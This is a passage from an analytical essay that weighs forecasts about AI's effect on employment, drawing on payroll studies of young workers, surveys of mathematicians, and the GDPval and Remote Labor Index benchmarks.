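Amodei's claim about entry-level jobs looks less far-fetched. It is generous to assume that AI caused the whole 19 percent shortfall and that young workers in exposed occupations are a fair stand-in for entry-level office workers. The shortfall grew by four points in the eleven months to June 2026, and at that rate it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030. On those generous assumptions, Amodei would be wrong, but not absurdly wrong, and AI is improving faster than when he spoke. If AI caused only half of the shortfall, he would be a long way off.

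People who dismiss the idea have also made claims that can be checked. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". His claim fits the national totals, but it fits the figures for 23-year-olds poorly. Marc Andreessen says that until December 2025 AI wasn't good enough to do any of the jobs that companies were cutting. If he is right, AI can't have been doing the work of the young people who were already missing from payrolls in July 2025. But employers can act on what they expect AI to do. Axios reported that one IT company told Federal Reserve officials it had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead.

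### Do people who know the work forecast better?

Radiologists knew more than Hinton about what would happen to their profession, but that is only one profession. Software is a useful second case because the people predicting its automation had worked in software themselves, and they were broadly right about what AI would be able to do. Computer programmers also have the highest exposure in Anthropic's study, at 75 percent.

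Their predictions about jobs have been less accurate. Advertisements for software engineers were rising in early 2026, as Citadel's strategist pointed out in reply to the Citrini memo. Young developers' pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' for a while after ChatGPT, perhaps because firms had stopped hiring the lowest-paid ones. The shortfall among young workers in the payroll data is about the same size when computing occupations are excluded, so software jobs aren't driving it. Knowing the trade helped people predict what machines would do to its tasks, but not how much more software the world would want once it became cheap.

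Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three researchers at MIT, surveyed 268 mathematics graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so they might be more pessimistic now.

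This finding counts against the idea that anyone who understands a job well will think it safe. Mathematicians know what proving a theorem involves, and many of them have watched AI do it. But a career in mathematics also depends on how many students need teaching and what universities can afford, and a graduate student may be no better at judging that than an AI engineer. The survey measures expectations, and a few years of academic hiring will show whether they were correct.

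The payroll study also provides a rough test of the argument from tacit knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations on how much they rely on knowledge from books and courses, and how much on knowledge from experience. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on book knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely more on experience. Only the second result holds when the researchers control for the share of graduates in each occupation. Leslie would predict that result, which is unfavorable for workers who haven't had time to gain experience.

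### Tests that practitioners wrote

AI companies have responded to the complaint that they don't know other people's jobs by hiring people who do. For GDPval, a test OpenAI published in autumn 2025, experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. At first the best model won or tied nearly half the time. By March 2026 OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.4 won or tied 83 percent of the time.

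Such a score is easy to misread. The 2026 version of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* correctly says that AI matched or beat professionals nearly half of the time on a fixed set of tasks. The 2025 version said that AI could match or outperform up to 47 percent of industry professionals, which sounds as if nearly half of all lawyers and nurses were now no better than a machine at their jobs.

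The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, gave a very different result. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, in fields such as architecture, video production and game design. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best system at launch succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects.

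Both tests drew on real work, and they appeared within weeks of each other. GDPval supplies a clear brief and the files needed for a single task, whereas a freelance project can require many kinds of files that have to fit together, and one broken file can make the project useless to the client. The launch scores are more than a year old and AI is improving quickly, so the gap between the scores is more informative than either score alone. An employer considering whether AI can replace somebody can compare the job with the work in each test.

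Even the freelance projects begin after a client has decided what to ask for. Neither test measures whether the AI would notice that the client was asking for the wrong thing, calm an angry customer or take the blame for a mistake.

### Economists and AI developers

Forecasts from different professions are hard to compare because they are seldom about the same thing. Humlum and Vestergaard contrast Amodei's prediction about unemployment with one about productivity by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. But Amodei also imagined an economy growing at 10 percent a year, which would require a boost about a hundred times as large as the one Acemoglu expects, so the two can't both be nearly right.

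Acemoglu's estimate is low because he assumes that AI affects a limited share of tasks and saves a limited amount on each. Those assumptions were sensible for the AI of a few years ago, but an AI developer would expect them to change. Several groups answered the Forecasting Research Institute's question about day-long software tasks. The public gave the latest date and superforecasters the earliest, and progress since then favors the earlier dates. These groups are too broad to show whether economists, programmers or radiologists forecast best.

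Economists have a poor record of predicting jobs too. Anthropic's study cites a well-known estimate that about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to being moved abroad. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate. The government's forecasts for each occupation have usually had the direction right, but they have been hardly more accurate than extending the past trend in a straight line. Anyone who claims to know what will happen to paralegals by 2030 should first have to show that their method is more accurate than that.
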